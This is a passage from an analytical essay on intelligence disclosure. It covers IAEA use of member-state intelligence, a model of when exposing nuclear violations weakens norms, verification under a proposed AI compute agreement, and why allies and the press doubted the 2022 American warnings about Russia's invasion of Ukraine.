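In the second stage, secret intelligence can lead to evidence that every member government can see. For example, an intercepted phone call may lead an inspector to a particular building, and he can report what he finds there without mentioning the call. The experts who announce the findings also have less reason to lie than the accuser does.

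The organization has to be able to keep a secret, and skeptics doubt that large international bodies can. Carnegie and Carson found in interviews that leaks of this kind of material were rare, partly because states gave it only to a short list of named officials. One official admitted that member states expected a few governments skilled in cyber espionage to get into some of his organization's systems, but he still thought the system useful because it kept everyone else out. That is less reassuring for AI, where the state under suspicion might well be one of those few governments.

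### The atomic agency's record

*International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) argues that intelligence agencies and inspectors need each other. Agencies are better at detecting the first signs of a hidden site, while inspectors can visit it openly and other governments regard them as legitimate. Acton notes that arms control agreements generally permit intelligence sharing with inspectors, but the practice remains controversial.

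For most of the Cold War, the IAEA could do little with a tip. Its inspectors visited only the facilities that governments declared, and before 1991 it had never carried out a special inspection of a suspicious site. After the Gulf War that year, the world learned how far Iraq's hidden nuclear program had advanced, and the agency began to use intelligence from member states more actively. In 1993 Hans Blix, its director general, showed its board American satellite pictures of two undeclared sites in North Korea. The agency demanded a special inspection, but North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. By then, secret intelligence could lead to a demand for an inspection, but it could not force the accused country to allow one.

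In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested whether governments share more intelligence once an international agency can protect it. They collected new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and examined every known case of nuclear proliferation. Their work on the IAEA and other organizations compares behavior before and after each body strengthened its protections for sensitive information. In the nuclear case, they found that governments shared more intelligence afterwards and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

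The rise in sharing fits their theory and Acton's observation that sharing became more common during the IAEA's investigation of Iran. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret. The agency's reforms followed the end of the Cold War and the discovery of Iraq's program, and they coincided with stronger inspection powers and easier cooperation against countries such as Libya. Any of these could have discouraged secret nuclear work. The data also presumably omit disclosures that stayed confidential, so some of the recorded increase in sharing could reflect which disclosures later became known.

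Governments that share intelligence confidentially can still choose what to share. Carnegie and Carson (2020) say in *Nuclear Proliferation* that governments can turn the "spigot" of information on and off, sending the agency plenty of evidence against their rivals and none against their friends. Countries with large spy services then have a strong influence on whom the inspectors investigate. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge this as a drawback of their own solution. They answer elsewhere that an agency can judge each submission fairly even if the supply is lopsided, and that it protects its reputation by rejecting bad evidence, but neither answer helps with violations that nobody reports.

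The other objection is that outsiders must trust a judgment they cannot check. In *Intel Inside* (2012), the nuclear policy analyst Mark Hibbs complained that specialists had spent a decade changing the IAEA's inspection system without explaining the changes to outsiders, including the agency's own member states. Russia objected to inspections driven by intelligence. The accused may be unable to check the evidence either. In 2008 the IAEA reported that it could not give Iran copies of some of the documents behind the accusations it wanted Iran to answer. Iran called the documents forgeries, and other governments had to decide whether to believe Iran or an agency that could not show them everything.

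Some people would prefer the IAEA to collect intelligence itself. An analysis from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued for this but expected objections from those who thought the agency's record did not merit such trust and from intelligence officials worried about their sources. Carnegie and Carson think governments will rarely agree to it, because an agency with its own spies could spy on the countries that created it. In practice the agency will depend on what its members choose to share.

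### When exposure encourages more cheating

Carnegie and Carson also argue, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), that exposing a violation can weaken the rule it broke. This is a separate argument against publicity, and would apply even if disclosure never led to the loss of a source. They describe two mechanisms. In the pessimism mechanism, governments discover that cheating is more common than they thought, and conclude that cheating would damage their own reputations less. In the threat mechanism, a government learns that a particular rival has gained a dangerous capability and breaks the rule in self-defense.

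Their model has three states: a violator, a bystander who might copy it, and an enforcer who has found out. The enforcer wants as many states as possible to obey the rule, and pays a small cost if it hides a violation. Call the value of each obedient state *v* and the cost of hiding *s*. There are three situations to consider:

- **The violator would back down if exposed.** Publicity leaves both states obeying the rule, worth 2*v*. Hiding leaves at most one, worth *v* − *s*. The enforcer publishes.
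- **The violator would not back down, and the bystander would obey anyway.** Publicity is worth *v* and hiding *v* − *s*. The enforcer still publishes, because hiding gains it nothing.
- **The violator would not back down, and the bystander would copy it if it knew.** Publicity leaves nobody obeying the rule, worth 0. Hiding is worth *v* − *s*, so the enforcer keeps quiet as long as *v* is greater than *s*.

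Carnegie and Carson compared these predictions with American policy toward 13 secret nuclear programs, using declassified documents to establish what officials believed at the time. The United States concealed what it knew in five cases, the same five in which the model predicted concealment.

| | Washington expected the violator to back down | Washington did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk that others would follow** | Published: Algeria, Libya | Published: Brazil, Argentina |
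| **High risk that others would follow** | Published: North Korea, Iraq after 1990, Taiwan, South Korea | Concealed: Israel, India, Pakistan, Iraq before 1990, South Africa |

Israel is the clearest example. By 1969 American officials believed it had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They feared Arab states would seek a bomb or Soviet nuclear protection, and that countries farther away would refuse to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the arsenal secret.

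South Korea's nuclear program worried American officials for similar reasons in 1975, but they expected to be able to stop it because the United States was South Korea's military protector and largest trading partner. They quietly consulted the countries that might sell South Korea nuclear equipment and authorized leaks to the press. South Korea suspended the program under American pressure in December 1976.

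The documents support the argument well because officials wrote them for each other, not for the public. But there are only 13 cases, and the motives are hard to separate. Carnegie and Carson concede that the United States had more than one sufficient reason to conceal Pakistan's program. In *Secrets in Global Governance* they use Pakistan to illustrate a different motive, protecting sources.

Their definition of publicity includes telling other governments or an international agency in private, as well as public statements and authorized leaks, so the eight cases of "publication" are not all cases of strategic declassification. They show that Washington often wanted somebody else to know. In South Korea's case, it told suppliers privately and used the press indirectly.

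Carnegie and Carson argue from the same model that concealment is also dangerous. If other states know that the enforcer sometimes hides violations, its silence no longer reassures them. They may suspect cheating where there is none and arm themselves as a precaution. The United States kept quiet about Iraq's nuclear program in the 1980s, and the discovery of that program after the Gulf War may have helped persuade governments to give the IAEA more power.

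Applying this to AI requires inference. The pessimism mechanism would probably matter most under a new agreement, since Carnegie and Carson expect rules to be most fragile when they are new. The threat mechanism can operate without an agreement. If Washington revealed that a rival was secretly close to building a far more powerful AI system, other governments might demand that the rival stop, or they might speed up their own programs. Under the model, the first question is whether exposure would make the rival back down.

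### Intelligence in a proposed AI agreement

There is no IAEA for frontier AI, but people have worked out how one might operate. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, give a detailed proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

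Limits that low would be easy to break in secret, so the plan relies heavily on intelligence. The members' spy agencies and police would work together to locate chips, using supply-chain records, compulsory reports, power consumption, secret sources and other methods. Whistleblowers could also report violations, and interviews with researchers would help enforce a separate ban on certain kinds of AI research. The system would therefore have many more sources than a few governments with satellites would.

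A technical body would coordinate verification under an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect little trust between the two countries and want each to be able to verify the other's compliance independently and to its own satisfaction. They acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

When the United States gave the IAEA pictures of North Korean sites, North Korea had no leading role in the agency. Under the proposed agreement, however, the most likely accuser and the most likely accused would run the council together. This suggests that neither would hand over its best evidence against the other unless the technical body could keep that evidence from the council. Each could satisfy itself through its own spying, but it would still need a way to convince everyone else.

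The plan includes challenge inspections, in which one party demands a visit to a place where it suspects cheating. If inspectors found a hall full of undeclared chips, they could report what they had seen, and the accuser might not have to explain how it knew where to send them.

Whether confidential sharing works depends on who can stop an inspection and how much evidence the accuser must give. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model. Any member can demand a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organization's executive council vote against it within 12 hours, so the accused cannot block it alone. If a council had only two members and both had to agree to an inspection, the accused member could veto it.

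The convention also requires the accuser to supply all appropriate information behind its suspicion, which again puts sources at some risk. An AI agreement could require less, perhaps only the site's address. But governments could then demand inspections on weak grounds, and a visit to a data center might reveal commercial and military secrets unrelated to cheating.

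## Whether allied governments believed the warnings

Governments could see the Russian troops but disagreed about what Vladimir Putin meant to do with them, a question no inspector could have settled. Jones writes that of the four European leaders Biden briefed in Rome, only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. When Avril Haines briefed ambassadors at NATO in mid-November, those from Britain, Canada and the three Baltic states agreed with her, but several others did not.

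The governments that believed the warnings early either had better access to the intelligence or already expected worse of Russia. Britain and Canada belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, and Britain had already seen most of what the Americans had collected. The Baltic states, which the Soviet Union had occupied for decades, needed little persuading that Moscow might invade a neighbor. Estonia's foreign intelligence service also made its own count of the Russian forces, more than 150,000. *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* (Abdalla, Davies and colleagues, 2022) reports that the service judged these forces would be ready for a full-scale attack from the second half of February.

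France, Germany, Poland and Ukraine had capable intelligence services and strong reasons to judge the threat correctly, but for months all four governments expected something much smaller than the invasion Russia launched.

### France and Germany

Étienne de Poncins, then the French ambassador in Kyiv, said that France had the same information about the troops as its allies but disagreed about "what was in Putin's head", according to a Guardian reconstruction carried by the Taipei Times. General Thierry Burkhard, chief of the French defense staff, told journalists in March 2022 that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. Abdalla and colleagues note that French intelligence did not rule out an invasion but expected Russia to wait for better weather before any attack.

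Dylan and Maguire add two political reasons. French officials suspected the motives behind the Anglo-American campaign, which was in fact trying to change French policy. President Emmanuel Macron also wanted room to negotiate, and he would have had less if his own government had been accusing Putin of planning a war. In February he spent six hours in the Kremlin and said afterward that he had "secured an assurance" against escalation.

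Burkhard has suggested that French military intelligence accepted that an attack was imminent only on the evening of 23 February, after receiving new intelligence from NATO allies. The Guardian's sources say that Paris was still ruling out an assault on Kyiv at that point, and de Poncins learned of the invasion when Russian missiles woke him. Both accounts could be true if the news reached military intelligence a few hours before the war and was not passed on. General Éric Vidaud, who ran that service, soon lost his job.

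In Germany, Olaf Scholz's coalition took office on 8 December hoping for a "new start" with Moscow. By mid-February, Scholz was warning Russia of "serious consequences" and calling its claims of genocide in the Donbas "ridiculous". Dylan and Maguire think the public disclosures helped change his stance. But Scholz could take a harder public line without expecting a war. He went to Moscow that month to argue for diplomacy, and on the eve of the invasion German assessments still rejected the idea of a full-scale attack aimed at Kyiv.

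It is harder to establish what the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, believed. On 16 February it told a parliamentary committee that Russia was ready to attack at any time but that nobody had given the order. Jake Sullivan had told reporters nearly the same thing five days earlier, so the two governments differed only over whether the order would come. Bruno Kahl, the BND's president, later said that his service had been confident of a large-scale invasion two weeks before it happened.

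Kahl, Germany's spy chief, landed in Kyiv late on 23 February for meetings the next day. Soon afterwards the German foreign ministry ordered its remaining diplomats to leave by road at once. He declined a place in their convoy, and Polish intelligence officers had to help get him out after the invasion began. His refusal and the ministry's order suggest that by then another part of the German government took the danger more seriously than he did.

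*We Never Plan for the Worst Case*, a study from the University of Bonn, attributes Germany's misjudgment partly to wishful thinking and a lack of serious strategic debate. There was some debate outside the government. On 21 December the military analyst Gustav Gressel, writing for a Berlin think tank, used public information to argue that the American estimates looked accurate and that Russia could launch a large invasion in January or February. Five days earlier Dumitru Minzarari, at another Berlin institute, had judged the risk of a large-scale invasion very small, though he could follow the same troop movements in the news.

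### Poland and Ukraine

Poland had long been among the European governments most suspicious of Russia, but its foreign intelligence agency expected only a limited attack in the Donbas. Piotr Krawczyk, who led the agency, said in the account carried by the Taipei Times that he had assumed Russian spies would tell Putin that Ukrainians were not going to greet his army "with flowers and freshly baked cakes". He also said that the Poles could closely observe the forces in Belarus that could march on Kyiv from the north. They saw mostly new recruits who lacked ammunition, fuel and training, and took them for a decoy.

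Poland changed its mind in the last two weeks before the invasion, sooner than France or Germany. It did so partly because of new intelligence about those same troops, which directly addressed its reason for doubt. On the evening of 23 February, the Polish government cabled its ambassador in Kyiv that the attack would begin that night.

Ukraine's leaders were divided. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, said publicly on 20 November that Russia was preparing to attack in January or February, an estimate he called "almost the same as our American colleagues". President Volodymyr Zelensky and his chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, did not expect a major invasion.

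Zelensky also thought the warnings were dangerous. He suspected that Russia's real plan was to frighten Ukraine into economic and political collapse without invading. In November he secretly sent a senior security official to a European capital to say that the war scare was fake and that the Americans were using it to put pressure on Russia. On 12 January, William Burns told him of Russia's plan to seize Hostomel airport. A week later Zelensky released a video telling Ukrainians to breathe deeply and not to rush out for food and matches. Jones adds that Zelensky feared a full mobilization would let Putin claim that Ukraine was provoking a fight.

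A president with those fears would play down the danger even if he believed in it, so his private conduct is better evidence of what he thought than his speeches. In the second week of February, Ukraine's border guards intercepted a Chechen commander in Belarus telling Ramzan Kadyrov, the leader of Chechnya, that his men would soon be in Kyiv. According to a well-informed source, Zelensky listened to the recording and remained unconvinced. He seems to have begun to accept the warnings only after 22 February, when an official handed him a secret report of a direct threat to his life. The next day he told the visiting presidents of Poland and Lithuania that they might not see him alive again, though his wife still went to bed without packing a suitcase.

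Several Ukrainian sources blame Yermak for convincing Zelensky that a major invasion was unthinkable. Yermak often spoke with Dmitry Kozak, Putin's deputy chief of staff, who had no idea how large an operation Putin intended. If Kozak dismissed the American warnings, he was probably sincere.

Abdalla and colleagues describe another mistake. Zelensky's advisers relied on a single sign of imminent attack, orders for certain tactical preparations that they thought any invader would need. Russia attacked without giving those orders.

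Ukraine made some preparations, mostly without Zelensky's approval. In January, a small group of military intelligence officers rented safe houses around Kyiv and withdrew large sums of cash, calling it a training exercise. General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the army's commander, wanted martial law so he could move troops legally. On 22 February the security council chose a weaker state of emergency because Zelensky still feared a panic. Zaluzhnyi's generals had rehearsed for an attack on Kyiv, but only on paper. On the last evening they mined the sea near Odesa and moved some units anyway, knowing they could face trial if no invasion came.

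Later evidence casts doubt on the view Abdalla and colleagues held in May 2022 that Kyiv's misjudgment had not undermined its defense. Zaluzhnyi says the lack of preparation badly hurt Ukraine, and by one estimate Russia had twelve times Ukraine's strength north of Kyiv when the fighting there began. A general in military intelligence defends Zelensky, arguing that an open warning would have sent millions fleeing and the country would probably have fallen. Nobody can test that claim, but it is a serious argument because Zelensky had to weigh the harm of a false alarm as well as the harm of a surprise attack.

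The doubters also reassured one another, since Ukraine and the skeptical allies could each take the other's doubt as independent confirmation of their own. Jones writes that when Haines briefed the allies in November, skeptics pointed out that even Ukraine was unconvinced. A senior official in Kyiv remembered the French and Germans telling Zelensky that the American and British warnings were nonsense.

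### Iraq and Operation Horseshoe

Many of those involved blame the Iraq War for the disbelief. One European foreign minister, recalling 2003, told Antony Blinken that "back then I was one of those who believed you". John Foreman, the British defense attaché in Moscow, spent the months before the invasion trying to persuade his counterparts from other NATO countries. "The reluctance to trust us was definitely a legacy of Iraq," he said in an account published by the Taipei Times.

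Colin Powell presented the American case on Iraq's weapons to the UN Security Council in February 2003, with George Tenet, the head of the CIA, sitting behind him. Dylan and Maguire recount that the Bush administration also used intelligence to lobby Jacques Chirac, the French president, and Jean Chrétien, the Canadian prime minister. Neither country joined the invasion. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction, so French officials could remember 2003 as a time when they were right to resist American intelligence.

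Germany had an older scandal of its own. On 8 April 1999, two weeks after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, the German defense ministry said that Serbian forces in Kosovo were following a secret plan, called Horseshoe, to crush the Kosovo Albanian guerrillas and drive out the Albanian population. Rudolf Scharping, the defense minister, said that people around the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, had apparently drawn it up in late 1998.

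The expulsions were real, but the evidence for a plan of that name was very weak. Heinz Loquai, a German general, argued in 2000 that the ministry had built the claim from a vague Bulgarian intelligence report. In *Operation Nebelwerfer*, a polemic in the weekly *Jungle World*, Dietl (2000) called Scharping a liar. Critics have since largely discredited the claim.

Horseshoe is more like the 2022 warnings than Iraq is in one respect, because it concerned a secret military plan rather than a stockpile of weapons. Scharping also belonged to Scholz's party, the Social Democrats, and some of its members may have remembered the affair. But this is conjecture, and the officials who told the Guardian about the legacy of old intelligence talked about Iraq.

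Allies' positions on the Iraq war only partly match their reactions to the warnings in 2021, which suggests that Iraq was not the main cause of disbelief. France and Germany rejected the American case in 2003 and doubted the warnings about Ukraine. But Canada, which also refused to join the invasion of Iraq, accepted Haines's briefing, and Poland, which sent troops to Iraq, doubted the warnings. The accounts of Foreman and the foreign minister are good evidence that Iraq mattered to some people. However, a service that misjudged Russia also has a motive to cite Iraq, since doing so shifts part of the blame to Washington.

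### Claims without their sources

After the November briefings, the allies asked for more proof. Jones writes that the Americans and British supplied some but withheld most of the raw intelligence. Dylan and Maguire think this secrecy did nothing to reduce French disbelief. Ukrainians also complained about it. Dmytro Kuleba, the foreign minister, pressed American officials for details in mid-November, but they offered none.

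By January the warnings were much more detailed, and Zelensky still did not act on them. Sullivan maintains that the Americans did not hold back anything that "would have made all the difference". He helped decide what to share, so he has an interest in thinking so, but the Chechen recording supports him. Zelensky knew exactly where it came from, because his own border guards had intercepted it, and he dismissed it. (A militia commander's boast is much weaker evidence than a war plan, of course.)

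Access to evidence did matter in other cases. Britain, which had seen most of the American material, believed the warnings early. Poland and France's military intelligence service changed their minds after receiving new intelligence. Concealing sources probably delayed belief, especially in governments that might have been persuaded, but it cannot explain why people who saw good evidence rejected it.

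Zelensky also judged the Americans by what they did. According to Jones, he asked why they had not sent Ukraine more advanced weapons much earlier if the danger was so urgent. Accusations are easy to make, so a skeptical listener will look for matching actions that require some sacrifice from the accuser.

### The belief that an invasion made no sense

A British defense intelligence official summed up the disagreement over whether Putin would invade by saying that the French and Germans started by asking, "Why would he?" while the British started by asking, "Why wouldn't he?"

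European analysts concluded that Putin would not invade because his force was too small to hold Ukraine. A Western service had obtained Russian estimates that only 10% of Ukrainians would fight an invasion. The analysts thought this figure absurdly low, but even 10% of the population was about 4 million people, more than 20 times the 175,000 troops in the American forecast. They were right that the force was too small, but wrong to assume that Putin had made the same calculation. The Russian estimates showed that Moscow expected most Ukrainians to welcome a takeover or put up with it.

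Abdalla and colleagues call this projection, the common error of assuming that an adversary reasons as you do. French analysts weighed the consequences that would worry a French government, such as those for trade, jobs and the next election, but Putin cared much less about them. Huw Dylan, who co-wrote the 2022 study of the disclosures, told the Guardian that skepticism is also usually safer for analysts, because they have more to answer for after wrongly predicting a catastrophe.

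This explanation fits the evidence best because it applies to all four governments, including Poland and Ukraine, where Iraq seems to have mattered less. It also explains why people who saw the same troops came to opposite conclusions, and why Zelensky reacted as he did to the recording. Sullivan, who spent months trying to persuade the doubters, came to the same view, saying they "were just seized with the conviction that this simply made no sense."

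### What Washington and London got wrong

American and British officials correctly predicted the invasion but misjudged how the war would go. Haines says they expected Russia to take Kyiv in a couple of weeks. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had no doubt that Ukrainians would fight hard but thought the capital would fall anyway. Officials in both countries assumed they would be supporting partisans against a Russian occupation, with the Ukrainian government in exile or confined to western Ukraine. When the invasion began, Biden urged Zelensky to leave Kyiv.

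Analysts erred partly because they relied too heavily on Russia's own reports of what its army could do. According to an account in the Taipei Times, an American intelligence official regretted having no Russian general on the payroll to tell them, "I haven't written an honest report in my entire career." Analysts also expected Russia to knock out Ukraine's power and telephone networks. Russia left both largely intact because it expected to be running the country within days, and the Ukrainians used them to organize their defense. Abdalla and colleagues suspect that the sudden collapse of the Afghan government in August 2021 had made analysts reluctant to be optimistic about another American partner.

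This pessimism probably made the warnings less convincing. In November, Oleksiy Reznikov, Ukraine's defense minister, asked the Pentagon for more and better weapons, and it firmly refused. He compared the Americans to someone who pities a neighbor with three days to live but doesn't offer him expensive medicine. If Washington held back weapons because it thought Ukraine would lose, and Zelensky took the lack of weapons as a sign that there was no emergency, then Washington's mistake about how the war would go helped discredit its accurate warning that war was coming.

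The European doubters failed to predict the invasion but correctly judged that Russia's plan was unrealistic. One intelligence official said that his service had dismissed the invasion because the idea of walking into Kyiv and installing a puppet government was insane, adding, "As it turned out, it was indeed completely insane." The Americans and British may have found the invasion easier to predict because they, like Putin, overrated the Russian army.

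### How distrust and low expectations combine

An example with invented numbers shows how a listener's distrust of the accuser and doubt about the event combine. Suppose an allied government initially puts the odds that Russia will invade at 1 to 19, a probability of 5%. The visible build-up doubles them to 2 to 19, or about 10%.

Then the accuser announces that it has secret evidence. Such evidence would appear with probability 0.9 if Russia were planning an invasion and 0.03 if it were not. Its likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.03, or 30, meaning that the evidence is 30 times as probable if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false.

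But the ally hears only the claim and does not see the evidence. It thinks there is a probability *t* that the accuser is honest and speaks only when it has the evidence, and a probability 1 − *t* that the accuser would make the claim regardless. So the probability of hearing the claim is 0.9*t* + (1 − *t*) if Russia is planning an invasion and 0.03*t* + (1 − *t*) if it is not. The likelihood ratio of the claim is the first of these divided by the second:

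(0.9*t* + 1 − *t*) / (0.03*t* + 1 − *t*)

With full trust, *t* is 1 and the ratio is 30, so the odds rise from 2:19 to 60:19, a belief of about 76%. If *t* is 0.6, the ratio is 0.94/0.418, or about 2.2, so the odds rise to about 4.5:19, a belief of about 19%.

| Trust in the accuser (*t*) | Likelihood ratio of the claim | Belief, starting from 1 to 19 | Belief, starting from 1 to 199 |
|---|---|---|---|
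| 1 | 30 | 76% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 43% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 19% | 2% |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 1% |

Even slight distrust, lowering *t* from 1 to 0.9, removes about three-quarters of the claim's force. The accuser then has a one-in-ten chance of making the claim whatever the evidence shows, which is a more likely source of a false alarm than misleading evidence.

Better secret evidence hardly helps. Even if the evidence always appeared before an invasion and never otherwise, the ratio could not exceed 1 / (1 − *t*). For *t* = 0.6 that is 2.5, which would raise the ally's belief from 19% to only 21%. Repeating the claim also does little, since an accuser who would make it regardless would also repeat it. The accuser has to raise *t* or show something that the listener can check. A government that used secret sources to accuse a rival of running a covert AI program would face the same limit.

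The last column of the table shows that an ally can doubt a warning even when it trusts the accuser completely. An ally that starts from odds of 1 to 199, a probability of 0.5%, still thinks an invasion unlikely after hearing the claim, and one that starts at 1 to 999 reaches only about 6%. A more pessimistic government that starts at 1 to 3 reaches 60% even with *t* at 0.6. This is roughly how the Baltic states could agree with Haines without seeing everything the British saw.

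An ally can also trust the accuser but disagree about what the evidence means. If Putin were bluffing, he would want his preparations to look real, so a French analyst might put the chance of seeing such evidence without an invasion at 0.3 instead of 0.03. The likelihood ratio then falls to 3, and even an analyst who fully trusted the accuser would put the chance of an invasion at only 24%. In De Poncins's account of the French view, everyone saw the same troops but disagreed about what Putin intended, which sounds more like a disagreement over the meaning of the evidence than distrust.

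The model is crude because it treats an untrustworthy accuser as one that would say anything. American agencies in 2002 mostly believed their main conclusions about Iraq, but they were wrong. An ally worried about honest error would raise the 0.03 and leave *t* unchanged, and the result would be much the same.

Even a government that thought an invasion only 19% likely could have good reason to prepare, if preparing would avert losses more than about five times its cost. Drafting sanctions or planning an evacuation is a small burden compared with being caught unprepared, so governments that doubted the warnings could reasonably agree to Washington's request to plan for an invasion. By mid-February, even many of the European governments had cut their embassies in Kyiv to a skeleton staff. The decision was much harder for Zelensky, because he thought that preparing openly might itself bring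 down the country.

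## How journalists and publics judged the disclosures

Most reporters had even less evidence than the doubtful governments did. On 3 February 2022, after State Department spokesman Ned Price announced that Russia was considering a fake atrocity video, Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked him for proof. Price answered that the claim came from declassified intelligence. When Lee asked where it was, Price said, "I just delivered it," according to the department's transcript, and offered him a printout of the opening statement.

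Lee and Price used the word "declassified" differently. Lee expected something he could examine, such as an intercept or an analyst's assessment. Price meant that the government had cleared him to make the statement. When Price cited the saboteurs Russia had supposedly already sent to eastern Ukraine, Lee replied that this too was only an American allegation.

Lee said the talk of "crisis actors" reminded him of Alex Jones, an American broadcaster who had called a school massacre a hoax. He also brought up the weapons that were never found in Iraq and official assurances that Kabul would not fall. Price told him that if he doubted the American and British governments, he could "find solace in information that the Russians are putting out".

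Price's argument about deterrence was harder to answer. He said the government was publishing the plan to stop it, so if Russia never made the video, that would not prove it had never planned to. "But then it's unprovable," Lee said. Both men had a point. No such video appeared, but suppose, with invented numbers, that exposure would make Russia cancel a real plan nine times out of ten. The probability of seeing no video would then be 0.9 if the plan was real and 1 if it was not. With a likelihood ratio of 0.9, a listener would learn almost nothing from the video's absence about whether the plan was real.

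The quarrel itself became news the same day, beginning with Axios' *AP reporter confronts Biden spokesperson over Russia allegations* (2022). The release was meant to draw attention to Russian deception, but much of the attention it received went to the lack of supporting evidence from the United States.

### Is an uncheckable claim transparent?

On the day of the invasion, Biden said that the United States had "been transparent with the world" about Russia's plans and false pretexts. An essay in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, disputed this. Officials had sometimes shown satellite pictures to support claims about troops, but they never showed evidence for their claims about pretexts. The essay used a standard that Eyal Weizman, the founder of the research group Forensic Architecture, calls "open verification", which holds that people who make a factual claim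 should present it so that others can test it.

The essay also warns that if Washington asks the public to take its word, Putin and NATO's critics in the West can dismiss even a true claim as anti-Russian hysteria. Price had in effect told Lee to believe either the American government or the Russian one, which ignored the possibility that someone might distrust both.

However, the essay misstates the claim it criticizes, describing it as an announcement that Russia had produced a video. Price said only that Russia was considering one. The absence of a video is therefore only slight evidence against his claim, though it would be strong evidence against the claim the essay describes.

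Price defended withholding the evidence by saying that showing it would expose sources and methods, and there is a good precedent for that worry. In *The West is a player in the Ukraine information war*, a CNN article published a week after the briefing, John cites the intelligence scholar Dan Lomas on what happened after Britain read out the Soviet telegrams in 1927. Moscow changed its system, and Britain's ability to intercept Russian communications suffered for years.

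This is a sound reason to withhold an intercept, but a much weaker one for withholding the analysts' level of confidence or the public evidence that pointed the same way. Just Security concedes that raw intelligence is often too ambiguous for public debate, which weakens any demand to see the intercept. Its more modest proposal is that officials support their claims with open-source evidence wherever they can, which would endanger no source.

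Lomas, whom John interviewed, suggested using a better messenger. When Britain accused Moscow of planning a puppet government, Prime Minister Boris Johnson was in trouble over parties held in Downing Street during the pandemic, and some commentators wondered whether the announcement was meant to save his job. Lomas thought the public would have trusted the intelligence agencies more. In the earlier example, a better messenger raises *t*, the listener's trust in the accuser, without exposing anything.

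Bret Schafer, who studied disinformation at the German Marshall Fund, suggested publishing the evidence later, as Britain did after the 2018 poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. The British government released details that helped Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, expose the suspects. But that crime had already happened and outsiders could trace the suspects, while a plan that Russia abandoned might leave investigators nothing to find.

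### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could check the build-up far more easily than the alleged plots. A reader who distrusted the American troop estimate could look at satellite pictures from companies such as Maxar, or at videos of passing equipment posted by people near the border. That evidence could not settle what the troops were for, as the Berlin analysts Gressel and Minzarari had shown in December when they reached opposite conclusions.

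Outsiders could partly check the claims about pretexts, because Russia was preparing its audience in public. In December, Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu said that American mercenaries were helping Ukrainian special forces prepare to fight in eastern Ukraine, and that someone had delivered an unidentified chemical there for "provocations". The Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, found that posts calling Ukraine the aggressor had increased by 200% on the previous year. This was good evidence that Russia was building a case for war, but it did not show that Russian intelligence was planning a film with corpses and actors.

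All four disinformation analysts whom John consulted believed the video claim, though none had seen evidence for it. They had reason to believe it, because Russian television had broadcast a false story in 2014 about a crucified boy, and Russia had passed off footage from the Balkan wars as scenes from its 2008 war with Georgia. But their belief rested on Russia's record, which they knew before Price spoke, so it is weak evidence that his statement could persuade someone who did not know that record.

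An essay in Just Security credits open-source researchers and journalists, rather than the official disclosures, with what the public knows about Moscow's plotting. That is fair for the false stories Russia put out, but less so for plans that left no public trace, which were the main thing the governments could add. The essay also acknowledges that open sources can contain forgeries and that independent researchers have biases. The Ukrainian case suggests that open sources would probably reveal some parts of a covert AI program and leave others to official disclosure, since a satellite can photograph a data center but not the purpose of the work inside it.

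### Weak intelligence in the wartime releases

The reports that cast the most doubt on the quality of the intelligence concern claims officials made after the war began. On 11 March, Axios' *White House: Russian propaganda could presage chemical weapons use* (2022) described officials' fears that a new Russian propaganda campaign was a pretext for a chemical or biological attack. The fear was reasonable because Russia had used nerve agents against Skripal and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

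In April, Ken Dilanian of NBC News cited three American officials in reporting that the intelligence behind such claims was less than solid. The story's headline described an information war that Washington was fighting "even when the intel isn't rock solid". Jacobin's *The Biden Administration Fed the Press Dubious Intelligence About Russia* (2022) recounts that Dilanian said on air that the intelligence "wasn't very clear about what exactly was going on".

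NBC Bay Area reported that month that the chemical weapons warnings were an attempt at deterrence. Weak intelligence may be enough for that purpose. If a warning has few downsides and the attack would be terrible, a government can sensibly issue the warning even if it thinks an attack is only 10% likely. But it should then tell the public that it is unsure, because the phrase "declassified intelligence" suggests certainty to most listeners.

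American intelligence analysts rate their confidence as high, medium or low, and most are reluctant to offer an assessment below high, according to *Fooling ourselves*, a Washington Examiner opinion article on the NBC report. The officials in NBC's report described a looser standard than the White House's rule that its requests must rest on high-confidence assessments. The rule may have come later, or analysts may have been confident of a narrower claim than the one the public heard.

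James Clapper, director of national intelligence under Obama, supported the releases but told The Cipher Brief that using the method more than once or twice would bring diminishing returns and a "boy who cried wolf" problem. His limit looks too strict for the winter of 2022, when the main warning came true after dozens of releases. The limit is easier to defend for the chemical weapons claim, where officials relied on credibility they had earned with much better evidence.

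Critics, in turn, overstated what the NBC story showed. The socialist magazine Jacobin took it as showing that much of the declassified intelligence released throughout the crisis was "dubious to nonexistent". A weak warning in March cannot show that, since Russia had by then launched the invasion that the prewar releases predicted. Russian-controlled Telegram channels went further, telling readers that American officials had mostly invented their intelligence. Detector Media's *The US intelligence data is mostly made up*, named for the claim it rebuts, called this a manipulation of NBC's report.

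### What people expected before the invasion

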